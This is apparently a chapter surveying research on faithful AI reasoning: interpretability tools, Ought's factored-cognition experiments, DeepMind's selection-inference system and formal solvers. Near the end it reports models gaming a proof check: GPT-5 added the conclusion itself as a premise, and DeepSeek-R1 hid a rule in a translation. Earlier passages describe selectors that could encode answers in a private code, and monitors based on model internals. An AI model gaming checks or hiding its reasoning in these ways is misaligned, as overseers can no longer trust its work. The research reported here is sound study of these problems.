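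The paper compares these unspoken words to a global workspace, an idea from neuroscience. In that theory, the brain runs many specialised processes unconsciously, and a thought becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that many of them can read. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. It claims a similarity of function, which interventions support. With the workspace suppressed, a model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences but struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and deleting the corresponding activity could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. So at least some of these words represent things that affect the model's behaviour.

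This may explain why Haiku described its addition incorrectly. If the two paths are part of the processing outside the workspace, Haiku could use them without being able to report them. This is a guess, because the examples come from later models.

The lens works best for concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that reveals intermediate steps more reliably.

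Natural language autoencoders go further and produce whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy receives a pattern of activity from the original model and writes a description of it. The other copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the pattern. As Anthropic explains, researchers don't know what a pattern really encodes, so they can't check a description directly. They use the accuracy of the rebuilt pattern as a test:

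score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt pattern ÷ error of always guessing the average pattern)

A perfect description would score 1, and the published systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even making sense to a person, since the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising drift. The descriptions remain readable, but they contain made-up details. If a text is about a dynasty, for instance, the description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and claims that recur at neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

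### Is a translation a causal explanation?

A translation is usually only part of a causal explanation. It describes the model's state at one moment, but a causal explanation must also include how that state affects the answer. A translation could accurately report information in a pattern even if the rest of the network doesn't use it, as with the idle neuron in the adder from the previous section.

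Editing the text can supply some of what is missing. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku plans its rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before Haiku began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same line to Claude Opus 4.6, and the description of its activity at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity. They added the difference to the model's activity and let it write. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

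So the planned word did influence the line, and the description was right about what it was. This explains the cause of one word, but only loosely, because the edit failed half the time and so didn't capture everything involved. It also doesn't explain how Opus got from "grab it" to "rabbit". For 36 + 59, a comparable description might be that the sum ends in 5 and is somewhere in the nineties. We would still need the links in the attribution graph, or a series of interventions, to learn that the 5 came from 6 and 9 and that the approximate size was computed separately.

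Another drawback is that the translator is itself a large neural network, so a person reading its paragraphs is trusting one opaque system to describe another.

Translations can still be useful leads. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The translations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the team to faulty training data, and inspecting it confirmed that somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

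### The case for continuing to look inside

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete accounts have proved difficult, while turning network activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

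Neither team has given up on studying models' internal activity. One of Lindsey's reasons is that the work has become more urgent, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The more a model can do this, the less a person can learn from its text, even if the text is accurate, so an unreliable reading of its internal activity may be better than none.

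Some researchers also think that full understanding is closer than these changes suggest. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in that network's last layer, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found that at least 99 percent made sense. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 percent of the neurons had one main function.

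If this is right, overlapping features are a much smaller obstacle than most of the field has assumed, and researchers could study neurons directly instead of using a substitute network that introduces errors. But as Cammarata acknowledges, the percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", and whether to count that as one job or three is partly subjective.

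*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, reports two sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the leading models' inner workings.

Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because naming a part is much easier than working out what it does in combination with the others. A feature for "6 + 9" explains little about how Haiku reaches 95 until we also know about the separate estimate of size. Clean neurons would make this work easier to start, but somebody would still have to trace the billions of connections in a large model.

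## People solving problems and judging arguments one piece at a time

Factored cognition would spare a reader from tracing billions of connections, but only if hard problems can be solved as small, separate tasks. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought studied this question with people because, as its *What we do and why* (2019) explains, the machine learning systems of the time could not handle open-ended reasoning.

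### From amplification to factored cognition

The idea grew out of a problem in training AI. Someone has to tell the system which answers are good, but no single person can reliably judge some questions, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. To get around this, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) that we start with a weak question-answerer and make a stronger one by consulting it many times.

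Christiano's example is the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The weak system can't answer it directly, but it can answer separate questions about how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). Whoever asked can then divide 2,000 by 360 and conclude that sugar is between five and six times as soluble. The system can answer the question about sugar without being told about the comparison with salt.

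Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, another post from 2016, takes the idea to its limit: a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a finite version. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get the answer at once. Now give each of those assistants 100 assistants of their own:

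100 + (100 × 100) = 10,100 helpers
10,100 × 15 minutes = 2,525 hours

That is more than a year of full-time work, and a third layer would bring the number of helpers to over a million. Yet nobody has thought about anything for longer than 15 minutes. If you use all 100 of your assistants, you have nine seconds per assistant to write the question and read the answer.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned amplification into a training method. A person splits a question into parts, copies of the current model answer the parts, and the person combines their answers. Training then teaches the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model can help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

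This avoids running an enormous tree of helpers but loses the explanation. Christiano and colleagues treat the split into small tasks as something to discard after training, and they expect that the model will generally not follow it. So a system trained this way is as opaque as any other. The written record explains an answer only if the system keeps working through the small tasks in writing.

The paper tested the method on five puzzles, such as finding where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find its place after 40 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 20, then ask where 20 more would move it from there. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the questions, and Christiano and colleagues say that the results give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

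### What the hypothesis says

Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* states the question carefully. Imagine a helpful person, H, who receives a piece of text, has 15 minutes to send back a reply, and then leaves for good. A procedure f can call on people like H up to n times and combine their replies in any way it likes. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that there is a simple f such that:

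for every task x and every other method g, there is some n for which f(x, n) solves x at least as well as g does

H has to be able to do each small task without knowing what the large one is. If the large task is a hard physics problem, the small ones must make sense to somebody who has never seen that problem and may not know that it concerns physics. Ordinary teamwork is much less strict, since an engineer who designs brakes knows they are for a car.

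Ought also assumed that all the workers want to help and have the same background knowledge, to separate the problem of splitting work from the problems of managing people. Even with these assumptions, it thought the strong form was probably false. If it were true, a crowd of newcomers with 15 minutes each could do anything that now takes a person years of learning. The statement is also not fully precise, because if a question is hard enough, people may be unable to tell which of two answers is better.

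Christiano gives the difficult case of a textbook on general relativity, written by people who have never learned calculus and have one day each. Probably none of them could learn the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who must still produce sentences that explain the theory correctly. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* asked what a tree of ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten questions, which makes more than a billion people. Christiano guessed that such a tree could go from no calculus to roughly general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

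### Programming in ten-minute turns

The first experiments were much more modest. From September to November 2018, volunteers played a relay game with puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually take a short program to solve. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player worked on the puzzle for ten minutes in a shared document and a code editor, then left. The next player took over the notes and the code.

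This was a loose test of the hypothesis, because all the players could see the whole puzzle and didn't have to divide it into self-contained tasks. Ought (2018) wanted to see what methods people would come up with on their own.

The 103 volunteer programmers began 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. This is not clear evidence of failure, because each puzzle got an average of 72 minutes, and one of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Many relays stopped early. By Ought's count, 15 of the puzzles had fewer than five turns.

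More time did not always help, though. The longest chain had 41 players, whose turns totaled nearly seven hours, working on a puzzle about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9. Their program kept a checklist of the digits it had seen, but one faulty line marked a number's first digit as absent, so 9876543210 was treated as having no 9. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, and it is probably why the group didn't get the answer.

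Computer code is about as explicit as written steps can be, and this program was legible, complete and the cause of its result. But a player had very little time, only ten minutes, to understand both the puzzle and a large program well enough to find the mistake. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes the general danger that everybody acts sensibly on the part they can see, but an error goes unnoticed because nobody sees the whole.

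One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the entire turn to read. The same player made the most progress when the notes ended with a clear next task. In one case, the task was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which required no understanding of the full puzzle. Some parts of these problems could therefore be solved separately, but a player first had to notice this and then spend part of a ten-minute turn describing the task for a stranger.

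The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. They had not run a proper comparison, and since most of the puzzles remained unsolved, nobody knows how long the relays would have taken to finish them. Ought also urges caution because some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either, players needed several attempts to get used to the game, and code written by strangers was hard to trust.

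### From solving problems to judging answers

In the same months, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with trees of questions instead of chains. Small groups worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The groups finished only a few questions, but Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

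In 2019 Ought switched from producing answers to judging them, reasoning that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a completed Sudoku. If judging in pieces worked, people could also let an opaque system produce answers by any method and use the pieces only to decide whether to believe them. A reader would then learn why the judges accepted an answer, but not how the system reached it.

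The first version was a game in which a judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a text, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole text, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions. For each question, another judge had to decide which expert's reply to believe, and could ask questions in turn. Neither expert could lie about what the text said at a given point, so an argument could always end in a quotation.

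These trees also grew too large. The most extreme had 42 subquestions and 195 separate pieces of work by 22 people, and it still had no answer after more than two months. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies through practice, but they mostly did not. It decided to use small arguments with a fixed shape.

### Claims about film reviews

Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that the expert considered at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim, whether true or false, with a small tree of evidence. Another expert added quotations from the review to rebut it.

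At depth 0, the tree contained only the claim. At depth 1, it added quotations for and against the claim. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each of which rested on quotations. Each judge saw a single step. One might see a subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely it was to be true. Another might see the main claim and its subclaims, and estimate how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged every step.

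The verdict followed a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every subclaim passes. This makes the verdict easy to explain. If a claim fails because one subclaim scored 15 percent, we can point to that subclaim and know that a passing score there would have reversed the verdict.

The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgments. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so it measured *precision* (the share of accepted claims that were true) as well as *recall* (the share of true claims that were accepted). *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that were right.

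| Depth | What supported the claim | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | Quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Subclaims and quotations | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. That gives a precision of 10/11, a recall of 10/24 and an accuracy of 34/49.

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. The effect can be large. In the depth-0 row, the judges had no evidence, and their median estimate was 50 percent for true and false claims alike. Yet the fitted rule gives them perfect precision, because it accepts just two claims, both of which happened to be true.

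At depth 2, the fitted rule took a value close to the lowest estimate for each step and passed the step if that value was above 23 percent. If the middle estimate has to be above 75 percent instead, precision falls to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.55. The results depend this much on the rule because judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

Under the weakest-link rule, even careful judges would often reject a true claim if the argument for it was long. The depth-2 trees had about four steps on average. If judges pass a sound step 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, a true claim with four steps has a 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, chance of being accepted. This is close to the recall that Ought found. With 100 steps, judges who passed 99 percent of sound steps would accept only 37 percent of true claims. Ought hoped eventually to use trees five levels deep to judge claims about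 whole collections of books. That would require far more reliable judgments or a more forgiving rule.

The experiment did not establish that depth 2 works better than depth 1. Some depth-2 judges had more text to read, and the difference in the results was small. Ought's staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) announced the results as evidence about whether amplification and similar approaches could work. Years later, a reader commented on it that the results seemed inconclusive and that no further update had followed. Ought's later work on the idea used language models.

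### Evidence spread over a whole text

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations, one calling the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the other calling the film "a movie about slumming brats". Someone who saw only these quotations could reasonably guess that the activists were in high school. But the full review made it clear that the reviewer meant they were immature adults, since one of them, for example, was a college graduate.

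The other expert could not get this across because a rebuttal was limited to 200 characters, and the signs of the characters' ages were scattered through a review that might run to 5,000. As Ought describes the pattern, the claim looks more than 60 percent likely to be true to someone who sees only the quotation, and less than 10 percent likely to someone who also sees the full text.

To see why a short rebuttal fails, suppose that the review contains five separate hints that the characters are adults, and that each one divides the odds of "high school" by 1.7. A probability of 60 percent means odds of 1.5 to 1, so:

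odds after k hints = 1.5 ÷ 1.7ᵏ

After all five hints, the odds are 0.11 to 1, or a probability of about 10 percent. If the rebuttal has room for only one hint, the odds are 0.88 to 1, or 47 percent, which leaves a judge close to guessing. Choosing the best passage doesn't help much, because no single passage settles the question.

A judge who gave this claim 60 percent would have drawn the right conclusion from the material on the page. The tree also explains the verdict well, since the judges had little evidence besides the quotations. But withholding the wider context keeps out relevant evidence as well as hidden influences, so the explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong.

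Ought proposed letting the rebuttal be a claim with its own tree of subclaims. The other expert could then write "the activists are adults" and support it with several subclaims, each based on a different passage. The judge at the top would read one sentence instead of five extracts. Ought had not tried this, but it should work when each hint makes sense on its own.

It is less clear what to do when the evidence lies in the effect of a whole passage. Another review spends a paragraph on the small cruelties that a character called Ruth endures: a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph suggests that the reviewer likes the film, but the reviewer never says so in it. Somebody could summarise it as "the reviewer admires the film", but a judge would have to read the paragraph to check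 that summary, and splitting it into sentences would destroy the evidence. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases too. Under one setting of the rules, the method rejected 12 true claims, and Ought attributed 6 of those rejections partly to ambiguous or indirect evidence of this kind.

Other errors came from steps that left too much for the judge to do. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, so the subclaims did not establish the claim. The judges missed the gap. The other expert could not point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, and none could show that the argument was missing a step.

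### What carries over to machines

Much of what went wrong was due to the human workers. A language model can read ten pages of notes in seconds, and copies of one model don't differ in skill as the relay players did. Christiano and colleagues add that copies have no office politics, can work one after another for as long as necessary, and need not work together efficiently. The combined answer is worth training on even if ten copies do only slightly better than one. So we can infer little from the four solved puzzles about how well a group of models would do.

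Asking several judges about the same step helps if they make different mistakes. Copies of a model are likely to share many of their mistakes, more than a crowd of people would.

Ought also ran some small experiments with GPT-2, a language model that is now very old. In 2019 it used GPT-2 to break questions such as "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" into simpler ones and look up the answers with Google. The system answered about 30 percent of such questions correctly. On estimation problems, such as estimating the number of cells in a tiny frog, GPT-2 chose the same steps as a person only 15 percent of the time.

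With the film reviews, somebody had to decide what to pass on before knowing everything that would matter, and better workers would not remove that difficulty. A perfect judge who saw only the two quotations about rich kids and brats would still think that the film was probably about high-school students. A current model could easily read a whole review in one step, but Ought deliberately limited what each judge saw, to stand in for material too large for any one judge. The difficulty remains for models because some material will exceed any context, however large, and a developer may also choose to keep each step small so that a person can check it.

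## A DeepMind system that separates choosing premises from drawing conclusions

In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (August 2022), Creswell and Shanahan of DeepMind described a system in which language models do small pieces of reasoning, some of which are done by models that are never given the question. They wanted the design to ensure that the written steps produce the answer, so that nobody would have to check afterwards whether the model had used them.

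The idea came from *Selection-Inference*, a paper published three months earlier by Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022). They tested language models on 50 tasks and found them fairly good at drawing one conclusion but poor at combining several. The largest model, with 280 billion parameters (adjustable weights), averaged 13.6 percent above chance on the 38 multiple-choice logic tasks. The models also did worse when given irrelevant facts. The team therefore had a model choose the relevant facts in one call and reason from them in another. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters scored almost three times as high as usual on ten of the tasks, and almost twice as high as with a chain of thought.

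### Connected and valid traces

Creswell and Shanahan take their definitions from textbook logic:

- A *reasoning step* is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of statements (the selection) and i is one new statement (the inference).
- A *reasoning trace* is a set of supplied facts, C, together with a sequence of steps.
- A trace is *connected* if every statement in every selection either belongs to C or is the inference of an earlier step.
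- A trace is *valid* if it is connected and each i follows logically from its own s.

A trace is not connected if it uses a premise that nobody supplied and no earlier step derived, such as "pilots dislike fog" in a trace about airports. A trace that goes from "airports have runways" to "airports should close at night" may be connected, but it is not valid.

These definitions apply only to the text, so a trace written after the answer could meet all of them. To make the steps cause the answer, the designers had to control what input each part of the system receives.

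### The runway question, part by part

One of the paper's examples asks what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The choices are feedback for pilots, flight information for passengers, more aircraft, and more runways. The system also receives three facts, which we can label as follows:

- sent 0: A runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
- sent 1: Airports have runways for airplanes.
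- sent 2: When an area gets more pathways, its traffic congestion usually falls.

The *selector* is a language model that takes all of this as input. It writes "sent 0. We know that sent 1", and an ordinary program replaces the labels with the sentences. The selector can only name statements already on the list, so it can't invent a premise, which keeps the trace connected.

The *inference model* receives only those two sentences. It infers that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, and the program adds this to the list as sent 3. The inference model can't direct its conclusion toward "more runways", because its context doesn't mention congestion.

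Another model, the *halter*, takes the question and the new conclusion and checks whether they are enough to give an answer. They are not, so there is a second round. The selector picks sent 3 and sent 2, and the inference model concludes that congestion usually falls as an airport gets more runways. The halter now finds that it has enough to answer. The program prompts it again, this time without the question, to pick which of the four choices most closely matches the latest conclusion, and it picks more runways. If the halter had not found enough to answer after a set number of rounds, the system would have answered "Unknown".

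The selector chooses partly at random, so the same question can lead to different traces. The system therefore develops several traces at once and uses another model, the *value function*, to estimate how likely each new step is to be correct. A step counts as correct if it is logically valid and lies on the shortest route to the answer. With two traces and three possible next steps for each, the system would score all six results and continue with the best two.

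| Part | Sees the question? | What else it sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Yes | Supplied facts and earlier conclusions | Labels of statements |
| Inference model | No | The selected statements | A new conclusion |
| Halter, deciding whether to stop | Yes | The latest conclusion | Yes or no |
| Halter, answering | No | The latest conclusion and the choices | One of the choices |
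| Value function | Yes | Supplied facts and the trace so far | A probability that the step is correct |

Creswell and Shanahan trained these parts separately on worked examples and never adjusted the whole system to improve its final answers. This avoids the problem Ought saw in end-to-end training, which lets parts drift from their original tasks.

### Accuracy in 2022

The paper used two sets of questions. ProofWriter contains artificial puzzles with rules such as "if something is rough then it visits the lion", and the system must decide whether a statement is true. EntailmentBankQA contains school science questions like the one about runways. The system receives only the facts it needs in the easier version of EntailmentBankQA, and also receives irrelevant ones in the harder version. Every system in the table used a model with 7 billion parameters.

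| System | ProofWriter | Science, needed facts only | Science, with irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, extended to give answers | 53.5% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| One model writes a proof, then the answer | 65.4% | 64.6% | 7.8% |
| One model writes a proof; halter and search added | 85.4% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Separate selection and inference; halter and search | 88.1% | 83.2% | 72.9% |

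EntailmentWriter is an earlier model that writes proofs. The paper's headline figure of 78.1 percent for the science questions appears to be the average of 83.2 and 72.9.

Most of the improvement came from the halter and the search. Once the proof-writing model had both, it did about as well as the full system, and slightly better when there were irrelevant facts. But it made up facts in 18 percent of the easier science problems and 40 percent of the harder ones, while the full system did so in at most 1 percent. Separating selection from inference therefore made the proofs much more trustworthy with little loss of accuracy. None of the baselines answers the question directly, so we can't tell from the table how accurate the whole approach is compared with an ordinary end-to-end model.

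### Did the answers depend on the trace?

To find out, Creswell and Shanahan gave the systems the wrong facts. A system that reasons from the facts should then fail, while one that answers from memory might still succeed.

On the science questions, the researchers supplied facts from an unrelated problem. Accuracy fell from 72.4 to 9.4 percent for the version with separate selection and inference but no search, from 64.6 to 30.0 percent for the model that writes a proof and then an answer, and from 50.0 to 23.0 percent for EntailmentWriter. Guessing among four choices would give about 25 percent. The baselines had to choose an answer, while the new system could output "Unknown", so its lower score may only mean that it guessed less often.

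The ProofWriter test is more convincing. The researchers supplied the rules but removed the facts, which made a valid proof impossible. The two baselines' scores fell only from 65.4 to 61.2 percent and from 53.5 to 53.4 percent, so their answers can't have depended much on the facts. The new system's score fell from 78.3 to 29.5 percent, mainly because it declined to answer 69.7 percent of the questions.

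That means it answered 30.3 percent of the questions, and nearly all of those answers were right. It could be right so often without the facts probably because the rules revealed the answers. One rule in the data, for example, ends "then the lion is nice". An inference model given only this rule might skip the conditions and conclude that the lion is nice. That conclusion is usually true, because the researchers had kept the rules that the real proof needed. In such a case, the written step produces the answer but is invalid.

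### What the guarantee assumes

The traces are guaranteed to be valid only if every inference is correct, and the design does not ensure this. On ProofWriter, the inference model was almost perfect when it received the right premises. On the science questions, only 64 percent of its conclusions passed an automatic comparison, although such comparisons can reject a good conclusion because it is worded differently.

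One published trace concerns the type of air mass that forms over the ocean near the equator. The inference model took the facts that air around the equator receives direct sunlight and that air formed close to the ocean is humid, and concluded that air formed close to the ocean receives direct sunlight. That doesn't follow, since air also forms close to the ocean in the Arctic. Yet the value function gave this trace a probability of about 99 percent, the highest of all the traces for three-step problems. The value function's training may explain this. The researchers made examples of bad steps by swapping a correct premise for a random one, so it had little chance to learn what a bad conclusion from relevant premises looks like.

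The system still reached the right answer, "moist and warm", although its last conclusion was only that the air would be warm. The halter must have supplied "moist" itself, perhaps because it associates oceans with moisture. A model can still use what it learned in training when it isn't shown the question, so the trace left out part of what produced the answer.

Withholding material can also cause mistakes. Another question was why fanning a wood fire makes it burn hotter. The trace included the fact that fanning adds oxygen, but its last conclusion was only that fanning makes the fire burn more quickly. The halter was given only that conclusion, and it chose "provides the energy needed to keep the fire going" over "adds more oxygen needed for burning". Ought's judges of film reviews had the same difficulty.

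The design also assumes that someone has supplied the facts. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledged that this is unlikely in most real settings and hoped to add a way to look facts up. That lookup step would also influence the answer, so a complete explanation would have to include how it selected facts.

### Can the selector decide the answer first?

The inference model can't steer towards a particular answer, but the selector could, because it sees the question. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes this problem in simpler systems, where one model selects words from a text and another classifies the text using only those words. Such a system is supposed to select and then predict, but if the selector makes a prediction before choosing the words, the system predicts, selects and predicts again.

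They imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran, whose writer was "disappointed" that the film was so short. Suppose a selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and to imitate the reasons people give. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the second model. The second model does base its decision on "disappointed", but a reader would never learn that changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the result.

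A selector might even encode the answer in its choice of words. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a beer review from which the selector passed on only a full stop, and the second model correctly classified the review as positive. If the selector includes full stops only when it has classified a review as positive, the second model can learn to associate them with positive reviews. This can happen when developers train the two models together and reward them for right answers. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to guess the decisions of such systems from the positions of the selected words alone. For film reviews, where chance was 50 percent, they guessed correctly 69 percent of the time with one jointly trained system and 54 percent with one whose parts were trained separately.

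Creswell and Shanahan also trained their parts separately, using correct proofs, so a private code is unlikely. Picking premises to suit an answer is harder to rule out. In strict deduction it can't lead to a false conclusion, because if the premises are true and the steps valid, no further fact can overturn the result. But the runway argument isn't strict deduction, because its rule says "usually". If the facts had also included "new runways usually attract more flights", a selector biased towards more runways could have left this out, and the trace would look the same. The tests with missing or unrelated facts would not detect this.

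The search could make the problem worse. If one candidate step in twenty contains a mistake that happens to support the favoured answer, ten independent candidates have a 40 percent chance of including at least one such mistake (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The value function, which takes the question as input, then helps determine which candidates are kept.

### Shanahan's argument for a logical framework

Even if all these assumptions held, an unexplained network would still make each step, so why should we trust the system more than a single model's chain of thought? *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) answers by comparing language models with theorem provers, programs that derive conclusions using fixed rules of logic. The rules work whatever the words mean. For example, if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. We can trust a theorem prover because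 each sentence it produces follows from earlier ones by a rule that never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

When a language model continues "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human, therefore", it is predicting likely words. The result is often a valid argument, but nothing guarantees that. According to Shanahan, we could fully trust such a model on its own only if we reverse-engineered it and found a mechanism that follows logic. The alternative is to put language models inside an algorithm whose steps depend on one another the way the steps of a proof do.

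The DeepMind system achieves this for the connections between steps. A reader can see which statements each conclusion came from, and knows that the inference model had no others to work with. Within each step, the inference model still predicts words, so it can produce a false conclusion from true premises, as in the air mass example. This is a good reason to replace it with a real theorem prover.

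### Translating the problem into code or logic

Many later systems do roughly that. A language model translates the problem into a formal language, and an ordinary program called a solver works out the answer. For the train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes, a model could write "(9 × 60 + 40) + (2 × 60 + 35)" and let a computer calculate 735 minutes after midnight, or 12:15. The computer receives only the formula, so the answer certainly came from the formula. How the model turned the question into the formula remains unexplained. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

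Creswell and colleagues had considered this approach brittle, and the runway problem shows why. "A runway is a kind of pathway" translates easily:

for every x: Runway(x) → Pathway(x)

But standard logic has no symbol for "usually". A translator has to either drop the word, which makes the rule too strong, or represent it some other way.

Solvers also need facts that people leave unsaid. In legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models are more accurate than solvers partly because they rely on unstated assumptions. Without those assumptions, a solver reports that the conclusion doesn't follow. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) addresses this with ARGOS, a system in which a model writes down the missing common-sense facts, where a person can read and dispute them. The paper's manual check of correct answers found sound reasoning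 in 85 percent of those from ARGOS and 72 percent of those from the same small model's chain of thought.

Separating translation from proof does not by itself keep a system faithful to the original problem. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from 2025, to solve in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In one version, the model translated the premises in a first stage, and in a second stage had to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. Over three runs of every problem, GPT-5 added premises in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed further, the added premise was the conclusion itself.

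On one of the two problem sets, 94 percent of GPT-5's definite answers were right when it translated and proved in a single pass, compared with about 70 percent when it used separate stages. The proving stage couldn't go back to correct a bad translation. It also read the original English and rewrote the whole file, neither of which the inference model in the DeepMind design can do. Because Kim and colleagues had saved the first translation, a simple program could find every added premise.

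A mistranslation is harder to catch. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a linking rule that whoever won the most medals at the place where a Games was held also won the most at that Games. DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial. The proof passed and the answer was right, even though the linking rule was hidden in the translation instead of stated in the proof.

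*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) also checks the translation. A parser based on a hand-written grammar of English works out the logical readings that each sentence allows. A solver then tests whether the model's translation is equivalent to one of them, and the system answers only if every sentence in the problem passes. The system answered only 25.5 percent of 20,058 ProofWriter questions, but all of its answers were right. When it skipped the check and used the first translation that ran, it got 76.5 percent of all questions right, and 85.2 percent of those it answered.

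Like the weakest-link rule in Ought's experiment, this check penalises long problems. Clark and Katz used small translation models, and better ones would probably raise the share of questions answered. Some questions would still go unanswered, because the checker also failed to reach a verdict on 22 percent of the correct ProofWriter translations.

A translation can also pass the check without matching what the writer meant. The grammar allows "some birds are not blue" to mean that no birds are blue, which few speakers would intend, and the checker accepted several translations of this kind.

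## Ought's program for finding the placebo in a medical trial

DeepMind's system used the same two operations, selection and inference, on every problem. Most practical questions need other steps, which somebody has to work out. By 2022 Ought was doing this for Elicit, its research assistant, which uses language models to answer questions about scientific papers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The researchers started with a very simple program, found which step had caused each wrong answer, repaired that step and ran the program again.

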